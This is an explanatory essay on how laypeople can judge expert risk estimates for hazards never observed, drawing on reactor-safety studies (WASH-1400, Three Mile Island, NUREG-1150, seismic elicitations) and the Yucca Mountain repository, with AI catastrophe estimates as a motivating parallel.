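# Building credible expertise about hazards from systems that do not yet exist

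## How expertise is normally checked, and what is missing when the hazard does not exist yet

Governments and companies sometimes have to make decisions about dangers that nobody has observed. A country that buries nuclear waste needs to know whether the waste will leak in the year 12000, and a company that trains AI systems needs to know whether a system it has not built yet could cause a catastrophe. Nobody can look up how often these things happen, because they never have. So the decision rests on experts, who give their reasons and often a numerical estimate, and a non-expert has to judge how far to believe them.

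With many experts this is fairly easy. A weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such announcements anyone with a notebook can count how often rain followed. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, did the counting for almost 13 million American forecasts, which they compared with two years of records from 734 weather stations. In the colder half of the year, the National Weather Service's forecasts for the next day gave rain or snow an average chance of 20.1%, and it fell 21.8% of the time. For forecasts three days ahead the average chance was only 16.8%, against the same 21.8%. (Some of that shortfall may be an artefact: the Service generally did not display chances of 10%, and Bickel and colleagues counted a blank as zero.)

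The forecasts drift a little within three days, and the forecasters can see the drift and correct it. Someone who estimates the chance of a leak ten thousand years from now never gets that correction. For estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, it comes only if the catastrophe happens, because even a century without one would fit an estimate of 1% about as well as one of 10%.

### What a layperson can go on

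The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can rationally choose between two experts who contradict each other. By an expert he means someone who holds a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and can use it to answer new questions. The layperson has no such stock and cannot referee the technical dispute, but Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that might still help:

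1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals of the experts by other experts, including degrees and licences;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. the experts' track records.

Goldman thought that track records might be the best of these, but a layperson needs some way to mark an expert's past answers without already knowing the subject. His solution is that a statement only specialists can check at one time may be one that everybody can check at another. For example, it takes an astronomer today to judge the statement that Santa Fe, New Mexico, will see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can check it by looking at the sky. An astronomer who keeps getting such statements right has shown the public that she knows something, even if the public never learns how she does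 it. Laypeople will also be able to check a prediction about a repository in the year 12000, but not until then, so the result can't help anyone today judge the expert who made it.

Take away the track record and the other kinds of evidence get weaker too, some of them more than one might expect.

Even when a hazard does not exist yet, laypeople can still read the experts' arguments. Most of the premises are too technical for them to judge directly, but Goldman says they can judge indirectly. If one expert answers every point her rival makes, and the rival does not answer hers, that is some sign that she knows more. He warns that quickness and polish can give the same impression. The test is also limited when nobody has experienced the hazard, because winning the debate shows that an expert has mastered the field's arguments, and the whole field may be wrong.

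Agreement between experts counts for less than it seems to, even in ordinary cases. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own word. He states the condition exactly. Suppose that expert X believes some hypothesis H, and that expert Y then agrees. Y's agreement is extra evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

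Y's agreement with X is evidence that X is right only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. If Y agrees 80% of the time either way, the agreement is no evidence, and the same is true at 40%. Two eyewitnesses who stood at different windows easily meet this condition, but two specialists who read the same papers and run the same model of an event that has never occurred may not. Self-selection makes the problem worse. *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, by a doctoral researcher on the subject, points out that AI safety researchers mostly chose their field because they were already worried.

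Credentials also depend on track records. Goldman argues that laypeople can verify a few experts directly by their results, then trust the people those experts train and vouch for. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, describes fields where this process has no starting point. He calls a field a cognitive island if outsiders have no test for expertise in it and it has no connection to another field where they do. Outsiders can't test expertise in particle physics directly, but it isn't a cognitive island, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anybody can see that reactors and bombs work.

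The best available reason to trust an expert on a hazard that nobody has seen is probably that their work draws on well-tested fields. A scientist who models a waste repository, for example, draws on chemistry and geology, which have passed many tests. How much trust carries over to the model depends on whether its conclusion rests on the tested part, which can be hard for an outsider to tell.

Only the evidence about experts' interests is still as useful when the hazard does not exist yet. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader can use that comparison without knowing any pharmacology. But this evidence can only lower trust, because having nothing to gain does not make someone knowledgeable. A layperson who compares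 the experts in a field will also miss any bias they all share.

The remaining way to check an expert is to examine how they reached their conclusion. *Evaluating expertise*, an essay on when to defer to experts, calls this a clear-box model of the expert and recommends it for experts with no track record. A black-box model counts only past hits and misses. However, examining an expert's reasoning also takes some expertise.

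### When experience produces skill

Psychologists have approached the problem from the other end, by asking when experience makes people good at judging and when it only makes them confident. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment. Gary Klein spent much of his studying people who judge well under pressure, such as the commanders of fire crews. They set out to write a paper about their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, give two conditions that an expert's intuition must meet before anyone should trust it:

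- The environment must be regular, so that cues which the expert can pick up now go reliably with what happens later.
- The expert must have had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive. They have seen many babies and found out soon afterwards which ones were ill. People who make long-range political forecasts fail the first condition. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study, in which highly educated specialists predicted distant political events no better than ordinary newspaper readers. A fire commander may work in a regular environment and still fail the second condition when he first faces a burning skyscraper with damaged heat shielding.

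Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician seemed able to predict which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues and did not wash his hands in between. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease himself.

Kahneman and Klein's most useful point for unobserved hazards is that a professional can be skilled at one task and unskilled at a closely related one. Auditors do well with accounts receivable but may do much less well at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. The people a government asks about a new hazard will usually be real experts on something related, and neither they nor the government can easily tell where their skill ends. An expert's own confidence is a poor guide because it depends largely on how consistent the evidence is, and weak evidence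 is very consistent when it is redundant.

The philosopher Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, arguing that expert judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices. The rain forecasts make this hard to accept as a general claim. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, had already found that American forecasters could assign reliable probabilities to their own judgments. Kahneman and Klein's conditions account for both the good forecasters and the bad ones. Larrick and Feiler's later handbook chapter, *Expertise in Decision Making*, also argues that learning depends on accurate feedback from a predictable task.

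These conditions are about intuition, so failing them does not make a repository model's equations wrong. But the modelers had to choose which processes to include and what range to allow each quantity, and they made those judgments without feedback.

### Six terms

Engineers, regulators and statisticians have developed ways of working that try to make up for the missing feedback. Discussing them takes a small vocabulary.

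- A *safety case* is a reasoned explanation, backed by tests and measurements, of why people can safely use a system for a stated purpose in a stated setting. Example: a file in which an operator argues, from rock measurements and corrosion tests, that a repository at one particular site will keep radiation doses below the legal limit.
- *Expert elicitation* is a formal procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them. Example: an analyst interviews eight volcanologists separately about the yearly chance of an eruption and pools their answers by a rule that she fixed beforehand.
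- *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Example: it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecaster said 30%.
- *Validation* means checking a model or a judgment against observations that could have shown it wrong. Example: a hydrologist predicts when dye poured into one well will reach another, and then pours the dye.
- *Warranted confidence* is confidence no greater than the checks a claim has passed can support. Example: a corrosion model that has matched twenty years of measurements earns a good deal of trust for the next twenty years and much less for the next ten thousand.
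- *False precision* is a number or range narrower than the evidence behind it allows. Example: an estimate of 3.7% that rests on one person's hunch.

Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. A weather forecaster could be perfectly calibrated by giving the long-run average chance of rain every day, whatever the sky looks like. Good forecasters also need sharpness, meaning that their probabilities move towards 0% or 100%. Calibration is a property of many forecasts, so nobody can judge it from one estimate of one event.

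### How small a risk can an argument establish?

Risk estimates in physics can be falsely precise. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, critics worried that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. According to the same work, the chance of a mistake in such an estimate is far greater than the estimated probability.

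Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this objection into a formula. Let X stand for "the catastrophe happens" and A for "the argument is sound". An expert who calculates a probability has calculated P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe given that the argument is sound. The person making the decision wants P(X), the chance of catastrophe. By the ordinary rules of probability,

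P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose that a model puts the risk at one in a million, that there is one chance in 1,000 that the model is wrong, and that the risk is 1% if it is. Then

P(X) = (0.000001 × 0.999) + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001 + 0.00001 = 0.000011.

The total is about 11 in a million, eleven times the model's figure. Ten of those eleven come from the possibility that the model is wrong, so refining the model's own figure would barely lower the total. Even cutting that figure from one in a million to one in a billion would reduce the total only to about 10 in a million.

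The chance that the modellers are wrong may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on how often careful work goes wrong. One statistical estimate was that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though most were rounding or copying errors.

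A risk estimate can fail because of its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was wrong because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. A model can also be too narrow even when the theory is right. The American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8 because its designers had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Errors can also occur in the calculations, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

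Their closest case is an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York State. Physicists had argued that its chance of producing a dangerous "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert everything it touched, was below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. With even one chance in 10,000 of a mistake at each step, the chance of a mistake somewhere is about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the risk the physicists had calculated. The argument did contain a mistake. It relied on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the visible stars, but Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that nobody would be left on a destroyed planet to observe it. The collider had been running for five years by then. The corrected estimate was lower, below one in a trillion per year, so the mistake had concealed no danger, but everyone who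 relied on the argument had missed it.

An estimate of a middling probability could as easily be too high as too low, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room below it, so nearly any correction is upward. Scott Alexander's essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* similarly argues that a doubtful argument should move people less far from what they believed before they heard it. If they are only 99% sure that the argument is sound, it can cut their estimate by a factor of a hundred at most, however small the probability it gives. Lotteries are an exception. A ticket in a lottery with a billion players has about one chance in a billion of winning, because a mistake about how the lottery works is no more likely to favour that ticket than any other.

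The main objection is that the two added inputs are themselves guesses. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody is likely to have accurate values for them. The table shows how much these guesses affect the total risk, in chances per million, for the model that gave one in a million.

| Chance that the model is wrong | Risk of 0.1% if wrong | Risk of 1% if wrong | Risk of 10% if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
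| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |

None of these inputs is absurd, yet the totals differ by a factor of about 900. Retraction rates help estimate the chance that the model is wrong, but almost nothing helps estimate the risk if it is wrong, because in that case the experts have misunderstood the world they are describing. Presenting "11 in a million" as the true risk would therefore also be false precision.

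I think the objection defeats the formula as a way of producing estimates and leaves it standing as a way of challenging them.

Ord and colleagues used it that way on the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and there are 6.5 billion people on Earth, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be under 0.15%, and they could find nobody who had given a reason for a figure that low. The collider has since run without disaster, but that is little evidence of who was right, because everyone in the dispute thought a safe run was by far the most likely outcome.

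Adding a second, independent argument helps more than making the first one more precise. Mangano and Steven Giddings based their 2008 safety analysis on three arguments, so its conclusion fails only if all three do. They first argued that any black holes would evaporate at once. If the black holes did not evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped similar ones made by cosmic rays, with no harm so far. If they lost their charge, dense stars would have trapped such black holes and died much younger than the ones astronomers see. Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, that modellers test their predictions on smaller, more common accidents, and that a "red team" try to show that the danger is real.

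Allowing for a flawed argument matters only when the estimated risk is tiny. If an expert puts a risk at 10%, the adjustment might raise it to 10.001%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, notes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. With those estimates, the doubt is about the number itself and where it came from. The essay argues that such numbers have to come from experts' qualitative judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice and nobody has anything better to use. That is a fair reason to ask experts, but it does not show how much their answers can be trusted.

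Nine cases bear on that question. Five come from nuclear safety and formal expert judgment: early estimates of reactor accidents, the waste repositories at Yucca Mountain, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant and Onkalo, and a method that scores experts on questions with known answers. The other four concern predictions of AI catastrophe, forecasts of AI's help with biological harm, a model of AI cyberattacks, and AI safety cases. The questions for each case are what someone claimed, how the claim was tested, and what the test showed.

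## Reactor accident probabilities, estimated first and tested by accidents later

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published an estimate of how often the core of a power reactor would melt. At the time, no commercial reactor of the kind it studied had melted. Five large power reactors worldwide have melted since, so this is one of the few cases where experts estimated the frequency of an unobserved accident and later got some evidence to test the estimate.

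A reactor core needs cooling even after the operators shut it down, because fragments of split atoms keep giving off heat. If the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts, and radioactive material may escape from the building.

### Adding up an accident that has never happened

In 1975, engineers had no records of meltdowns, so they estimated the probability of one from records of broken pumps, valves and diesel generators. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, splits an accident into steps, gives each step a probability and combines them using two kinds of diagram. An event tree traces everything that could follow an initial failure, and a fault tree traces a failure back to its possible causes.

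Suppose a large cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). Emergency pumps must then flood the core, and they need electric power. How likely is the power to fail?

A fault tree answers that question. The pumps run on alternating current, and the controls that switch it on run on direct current, so losing either one is enough. Engineers call this an OR gate, and they add the probabilities. Alternating current comes from the grid or from the plant's own diesel generators, so both must fail before it is lost. That is an AND gate, and the probabilities multiply. If the grid fails 2% of the time and the diesels 5% of the time, then

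P(no alternating current) = 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001.

If direct current also fails with probability 0.001, then

P(no power) ≈ 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002.

The event tree starts with the broken pipe and uses this figure. The pumps might, for example, fail 0.3% of the time even when they have power.

| After the pipe breaks | Frequency per reactor-year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power works, pumps work | about 0.001 | core stays cool |
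| Power works, pumps fail | 0.001 × 0.003 = 0.000003 | core melts |
| Power fails | 0.001 × 0.002 = 0.000002 | core melts |

The two bad paths add up to 5 in a million, or one melt in 200,000 reactor-years.

Multiplying these probabilities assumes that the failures are independent. If one pipe break in 200 comes from an earthquake that also knocks out the grid and the diesels, the chance of losing power rises from 0.002 to about 0.007, and the frequency of melts doubles to 10 in a million. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is easy to leave out because each component's own record looks as good as before.

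Early attempts to estimate the probability of reactor accidents went badly wrong. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes one from the mid-1960s. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC, hired a Californian firm to estimate the chance of a catastrophic accident. The firm put it between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. At the lower figure, the average wait for a catastrophe at one reactor would be about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The Atomic Energy Commission did not believe the estimate and attributed the large error to common causes, meaning single events that make several parts fail together.

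### One melt in 20,000 reactor-years

The Commission tried again in 1972, under pressure from a senator who wanted to see an alarming accident study that it had never released. It recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who warned that the data might be too poor for accurate results. The project involved about 60 people, took three years and cost about four million dollars. It produced the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known by its document number, WASH-1400.

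Rasmussen's team analysed two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. A few hundred reactor-years of operation had produced too few component failures for reliable statistics, so the team borrowed failure rates from coal-fired plants and chemical works. For most of these rates, the top of the range was 10 or 100 times the bottom. The team used a computer to draw random values from the ranges repeatedly and find how uncertain the combined result was.

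The team estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, with an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction. For the 100 reactors that the country expected to have by about 1980, this meant a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year. The team expected most melts to kill nobody. In the executive summary, it put the chance of an accident at any of the 100 reactors killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year, and remarked that a meteor was equally likely to do so.

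The analysts admitted that nobody could prove they had thought of every way to melt a core, but they thought it unlikely that they had overlooked an accident that would change the total much. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) consider the classical method a poor fit for AI without significant changes, because it assumes that engineers can list the failures in advance.

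### What the reviewers found

In 1977 Congressman Morris Udall complained to the NRC that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC appointed seven reviewers, led by the physicist Harold Lewis and including past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were sure that a factor of 5 understated its uncertainty.

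Their most striking example concerns control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core. Rasmussen's team wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would fail together. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 tries. If the rods fail independently, the chance for all three is

(10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹².

If instead one rod failure in a hundred comes with the failure of all the others, the chance is

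10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶.

The team treated these as a lower and an upper bound and took their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is 10⁻⁹. Their ordinary average is 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher, and the team had no evidence for preferring one average to the other. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They would have preferred a pair of bounds to a single number.

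Records gave a rough check on a related estimate. In 659 reactor-years of experience, the NRC's staff knew of one case where a test found a reactor's shutdown system out of order. Lewis and colleagues calculated from this that the system would fail about 6 of every 100,000 times it was needed, four or five times Rasmussen's figure.

They also objected that the team had applied its results for two reactors to 98 others without adding any uncertainty. The boiling-water reactor in the study had an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated chance of one type of core melt by a factor of 10, but many other reactors lacked one.

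Some errors overstated the risk. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, but the operators made emergency repairs and shut the reactors down safely. Rasmussen's team had no way to assign a probability to that kind of improvisation, so they underestimated the operators' ability to prevent an accident.

The reviewers were surprisingly untroubled by the study's use of opinion. Engineers had guessed the chances of single steps, usually ones they had experience of, rather than the chance of a core melt as a whole. Lewis and colleagues compared them to racing handicappers, whose odds match the results well over many races. This fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition. The reviewers worried about steps that nobody had experience of, such as the rupture of the steel vessel around the core.

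The nuclear industry's supporters replied that the study was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* found that the average estimate was probably 12 times too high. But it also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, so it agreed with Lewis that the study understated the uncertainty.

On January 18, 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement withdrawing the agency's endorsement of the executive summary (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable, but it kept the method and told its staff to use it mainly for comparing possible accidents.

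### Three Mile Island

Sixty-nine days later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The pumps in its secondary cooling loop stopped, and the backup pumps failed to deliver water because of a maintenance error. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but it stuck open while the control panel showed it closed, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread what was happening and turned off pumps that the core needed.

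Rasmussen's team had been right about the type of accident. Before the study, engineers had worried most about a large pipe suddenly bursting. The team found that small leaks mattered more, because the pressure stays high and operators have to use different pumps. It also ranked human error among the main contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was giving neither finding enough attention in its research and regulation. The team was also right that the containment building could hold most of the radioactive material after severe core damage.

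The study had missed the particular sequence of events at Three Mile Island. Bartel notes that its analysis of Surry contained no path in which operators misread an instrument and then turned off pumps they needed. Surry also had steam generators from a different manufacturer, so the study could not have described Three Mile Island exactly.

The accident also came early. Lewis and colleagues had counted about 300 reactor-years of American experience with large commercial reactors. At the study's estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing one in that time was about 1.5%. At the top of the study's range, one in 4,000, it was about 7%. The reactor melted only partly, but it still counts as a melt because Rasmussen's team had decided to treat every partial melt as a full one. A single early accident is weak evidence that the estimate was too low, but stronger evidence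 that the reviewers were right to distrust the study's uncertainty range of a factor of 5.

### A better way to ask experts

The NRC's next big study, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually called NUREG-1150, covered five plants. It needed expert opinion on matters that few people had observed, such as how a containment building behaves while the fuel inside it melts. The first round relied mainly on the project's own staff and other in-house experts, and outside reviewers attacked it. The project then started again, and *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems* reports that about 40 experts from universities, consulting firms and national laboratories supplied around 1,000 probability distributions.

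The second round became a model for later expert elicitation. Winkler, Hora and Baca (1992), in *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*, describe the standard steps and how the NUREG-1150 team carried out several of them:

1. **Choose the issues.** Elicitation is slow, so the team kept it for questions that it expected to contribute most to the risk.
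2. **Choose the experts.** People with a stake in the answer could give evidence but did not sit on the panel. One employee of a pump manufacturer testified about how a pump behaves under severe stress, and the panel decided how much to believe.
3. **Train them.** Engineers who know everything about steel may never have stated a belief as a probability. They practised, and learned about common biases.
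4. **Split the question.** An expert may find it hard to give the chance that a containment building bursts. It is easier to estimate how high the pressure will go and how much the walls can take, and an analyst can calculate the rest. Each question should be so clear that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means.
5. **Leave time to study.** The experts met, took away large numbers of reports, and met again about eight weeks later to present their analyses.
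6. **Question each expert alone.** The interviewer asks about the extremes first. Someone who starts with a best guess tends to stay too close to it.
7. **Combine the answers.** The project averaged the experts' distributions with equal weights, and did not weight them by their scores on questions with known answers.

These steps let a reader see who gave which number and why, and they prevent a loud colleague from pulling everybody towards his own view. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* adds that the process made a comprehensive uncertainty analysis possible, which Rasmussen's study had lacked. Reviewers liked the second round much better than the first.

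Their approval did not show that the 1,000 distributions were right, because nobody could test them against meltdowns at the five plants. NUREG-1150 found the plants somewhat safer than Rasmussen's team had, but the two studies shared much of their method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. The NRC still relies on elicitation where data are sparse, and its recent instructions are in *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024).

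### Two earthquake studies that disagreed

During the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute, working for the industry, each asked experts how often strong earthquakes would shake reactor sites in the eastern United States. Reactor owners needed to know this, but large earthquakes are rare there, and the written record covers only a few centuries. Both groups published their main results in 1989, and the experts' answers differed greatly between the two studies.

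NUREG-1150 calculated the frequency of core damage from earthquakes at Peach Bottom twice, once with each group's results. The average was about 77 per million reactor-years with Livermore's results and about 3 per million with the Institute's, a difference of about 25 times. The medians were closer, at about 4.4 and 0.7 per million.

An average can run far ahead of a median when a few experts hold extreme views. Imagine five experts, four of whom think that violent shaking comes once in 100,000 years, while the fifth says once in 1,000 years. The median is once in 100,000 years. The average is

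(4 × 0.00001 + 0.001) / 5 ≈ 0.0002,

or about once in 5,000 years, and the fifth expert alone supplies 96% of it.

Livermore used five experts on ground motion, meaning how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake. One of them favoured a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others did, and at many sites his estimates raised the average so much that Livermore also published results without them. The Institute had organised its experts into six teams that worked from a shared set of data, and had used a narrower set of ground-motion models. When Livermore questioned its experts again, more carefully, in the early 1990s, its estimates fell and much of the gap with the Institute's estimates closed.

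None of this shows the fifth expert was wrong. Dropping him because he disagreed would have made the result look more certain without any new evidence about earthquakes. But keeping him at a fixed weight of one-fifth meant the estimated hazard at dozens of reactors depended heavily on whom Livermore had happened to invite.

The NRC, the Department of Energy and the Institute set up a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to sort this out. Robert Budnitz, who had sat on the Lewis committee, chaired it. In 1997 it concluded that the two studies had disagreed largely because of how they had used their experts. Its guidance asks panel members to act as evaluators, who weigh every credible model against the same data, rather than as advocates for their own models. They challenge each other in workshops. A facilitator who knows the subject runs the process and may weight the experts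 unequally if there is a good reason. Peer reviewers follow the study from the start, while it can still be changed.

The panel aims to represent the range of views that the informed technical community would hold if it had done the study itself. This makes the result depend less on which experts take part, which would have helped in the 1980s. But the aim is still to describe opinion, so if most seismologists share a mistake, a perfect SSHAC study will reproduce it, for the same reason that Goldman's thousand followers add no evidence to their guru's opinion.

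### Fifty years of reactors

By late 2026 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 21,000 reactor-years. One core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. This count leaves out small early reactors and accidents in which only a few fuel elements melted, like the two at Saint-Laurent in France. The table compares these core melts with the 1975 figure of one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Its last column gives the chance of at least as many as occurred if the figure was right and each event was independent.

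| What to count | Observed | Reactor-years | Expected in 1975 | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American melts | 1 | about 5,000 | 0.25 | 22% |
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | about 21,000 | 1 | 9% |
| Melted cores worldwide | 5 | about 21,000 | 1 | 0.5% |

The last row makes the estimate look worse than it should, because it treats the three melts at Fukushima as independent when one tsunami caused them all. The second row is fairer, and it suggests that one in 20,000 was probably too low for the world as a whole, perhaps by a factor of 3. Even the rate in the last row, one melt in about 4,200 reactor-years, falls just inside Rasmussen's range. His estimate was respectable for something that had never happened, and far better than the mid-1960s estimate for catastrophic accidents. If they had been as rare as that estimate, 1 in 100 million per year, the chance of even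 one by now would be about 1 in 5,000.

Engineers object to the worldwide rows because Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors, while Chernobyl was a Soviet design that could surge in power and had no Western-style containment building. The objection is fair for Chernobyl but weaker for Fukushima, where two of the three reactors that melted down were the same General Electric type as Peach Bottom.

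The sociologist John Downer thinks such replies are part of the problem. After an accident, he argues, experts explain why it does not count against their calculations: the design was different, the staff broke the rules, or engineers have since fixed the flaw. Each explanation may be true, but if one is always available, neither accidents nor years without them can test the calculations. In *Nuclear Plant Safety Risks*, the Union of Concerned Scientists complains more specifically that risk studies assume fewer mistakes by workers than experience shows.

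Downer's argument is strongest against very small probabilities. Designers of some newer reactors claim less than one melt in a million reactor-years. Supporting that from experience alone, at the usual 95% confidence, would take about three million reactor-years without a melt, or 7,500 years with 400 reactors running. In a 1978 footnote, Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis committee, doubted that anyone could use the method to be highly confident that melts were much rarer than experience had already shown.

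The practitioners' best reply is that the study's list of weak points was more useful than its total, because owners can act on the list even when the total is doubtful. Bartel reports that Budnitz called the study "a major intellectual accomplishment" and said, looking back after 40 years, that it had captured every important accident sequence and got the frequencies more or less right. For one type of reactor, the largest contributor to the total that Rasmussen's team found was a problem with a check valve, and the owners of the affected reactors had dealt with it by 1978. The team also identified the loss of all alternating current as an important danger. The NRC made a rule about that danger in 1988, and a loss of this kind led to the meltdowns at Fukushima after the tsunami.

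The ranking has therefore passed more tests than the total has, but it is subject to the same uncertainty. Rasmussen's team concluded that earthquakes and fires added almost nothing to the risk, but Lewis and colleagues were not convinced. NUREG-1150 estimated that failures inside Peach Bottom would cause core damage about 4.5 times in a million reactor-years. Earthquakes were a far bigger danger there than internal failures according to Livermore's results, but a smaller one according to the Institute's.

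## Yucca Mountain: projecting a repository over ten thousand years

Reactor meltdowns eventually provided some evidence for checking reactor accident estimates. A nuclear waste repository will provide no such evidence within anyone's lifetime. The United States planned one under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and its designers expected almost no radioactive material to reach people for thousands of years, so a good design and a bad one would have looked the same for centuries.

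Yucca Mountain is a ridge of volcanic rock in the desert, about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas. In 1987, Congress decided to study only this site. *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit appeals court, describes the plan. Up to 70,000 metric tons of nuclear waste, nine-tenths of it spent fuel from power plants, would lie in more than fifty tunnels, 1,000 feet below the surface and 1,000 feet above the water table. Some of the waste would stay radioactive almost indefinitely, with half of the iodine-129 remaining after 17 million years.

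The Department of Energy, which ran the project, had to show that people living nearby would be safe. Its main tool was a *performance assessment*, a linked set of computer models that projects how a repository will behave and the radiation dose people may receive. *Progression of performance assessment modeling for the Yucca Mountain disposal system* (Rechard, Wilson and Sevougian, 2013) describes seven assessments made between 1982 and 2008, the last of which supported a licence application. Funding ended in 2010, and Yucca Mountain, unlike Finland's repository at Onkalo, never received its licence.

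### From rain to a dose

Outside experts looked hardest at the 1998 version. It followed the water:

1. Rain and snow fall on the mountain, and some of the water soaks in. The modellers put this at about 7 millimetres a year today and about 40 as a long-term average, because they expected the climate to turn cooler and wetter.
2. The water moves down through the rock, mostly along fractures. Little of it drips into the tunnels, because water clings to narrow cracks and tends to flow around an open space. In the model, nothing drips until the flow exceeds 2 or 3 millimetres a year.
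3. Heat from the waste keeps the canisters dry for about 2,000 years. After that, water can corrode them, first an outer layer of steel and then an inner layer of C-22, a nickel alloy.
4. Once a canister has a hole, water reaches the fuel rods. Each rod has a *cladding*, a metal tube less than a millimetre thick, and water can dissolve the fuel only where this tube has failed.
5. Dissolved material sinks to the water table and then travels about 20 kilometres through groundwater. Technetium and iodine make the journey in about 1,000 years. Neptunium and plutonium take much longer because they stick to the rock.
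6. People in the Amargosa Valley pump up the water, drink it and irrigate their crops with it. A final model turns the contamination into a yearly dose.

Every step needed numbers that nobody knew exactly, so a computer repeatedly drew a random value for each number from a range, as in Rasmussen's reactor study. Each run of the chain gave a dose for every year, and many runs together gave a spread of doses and an average.

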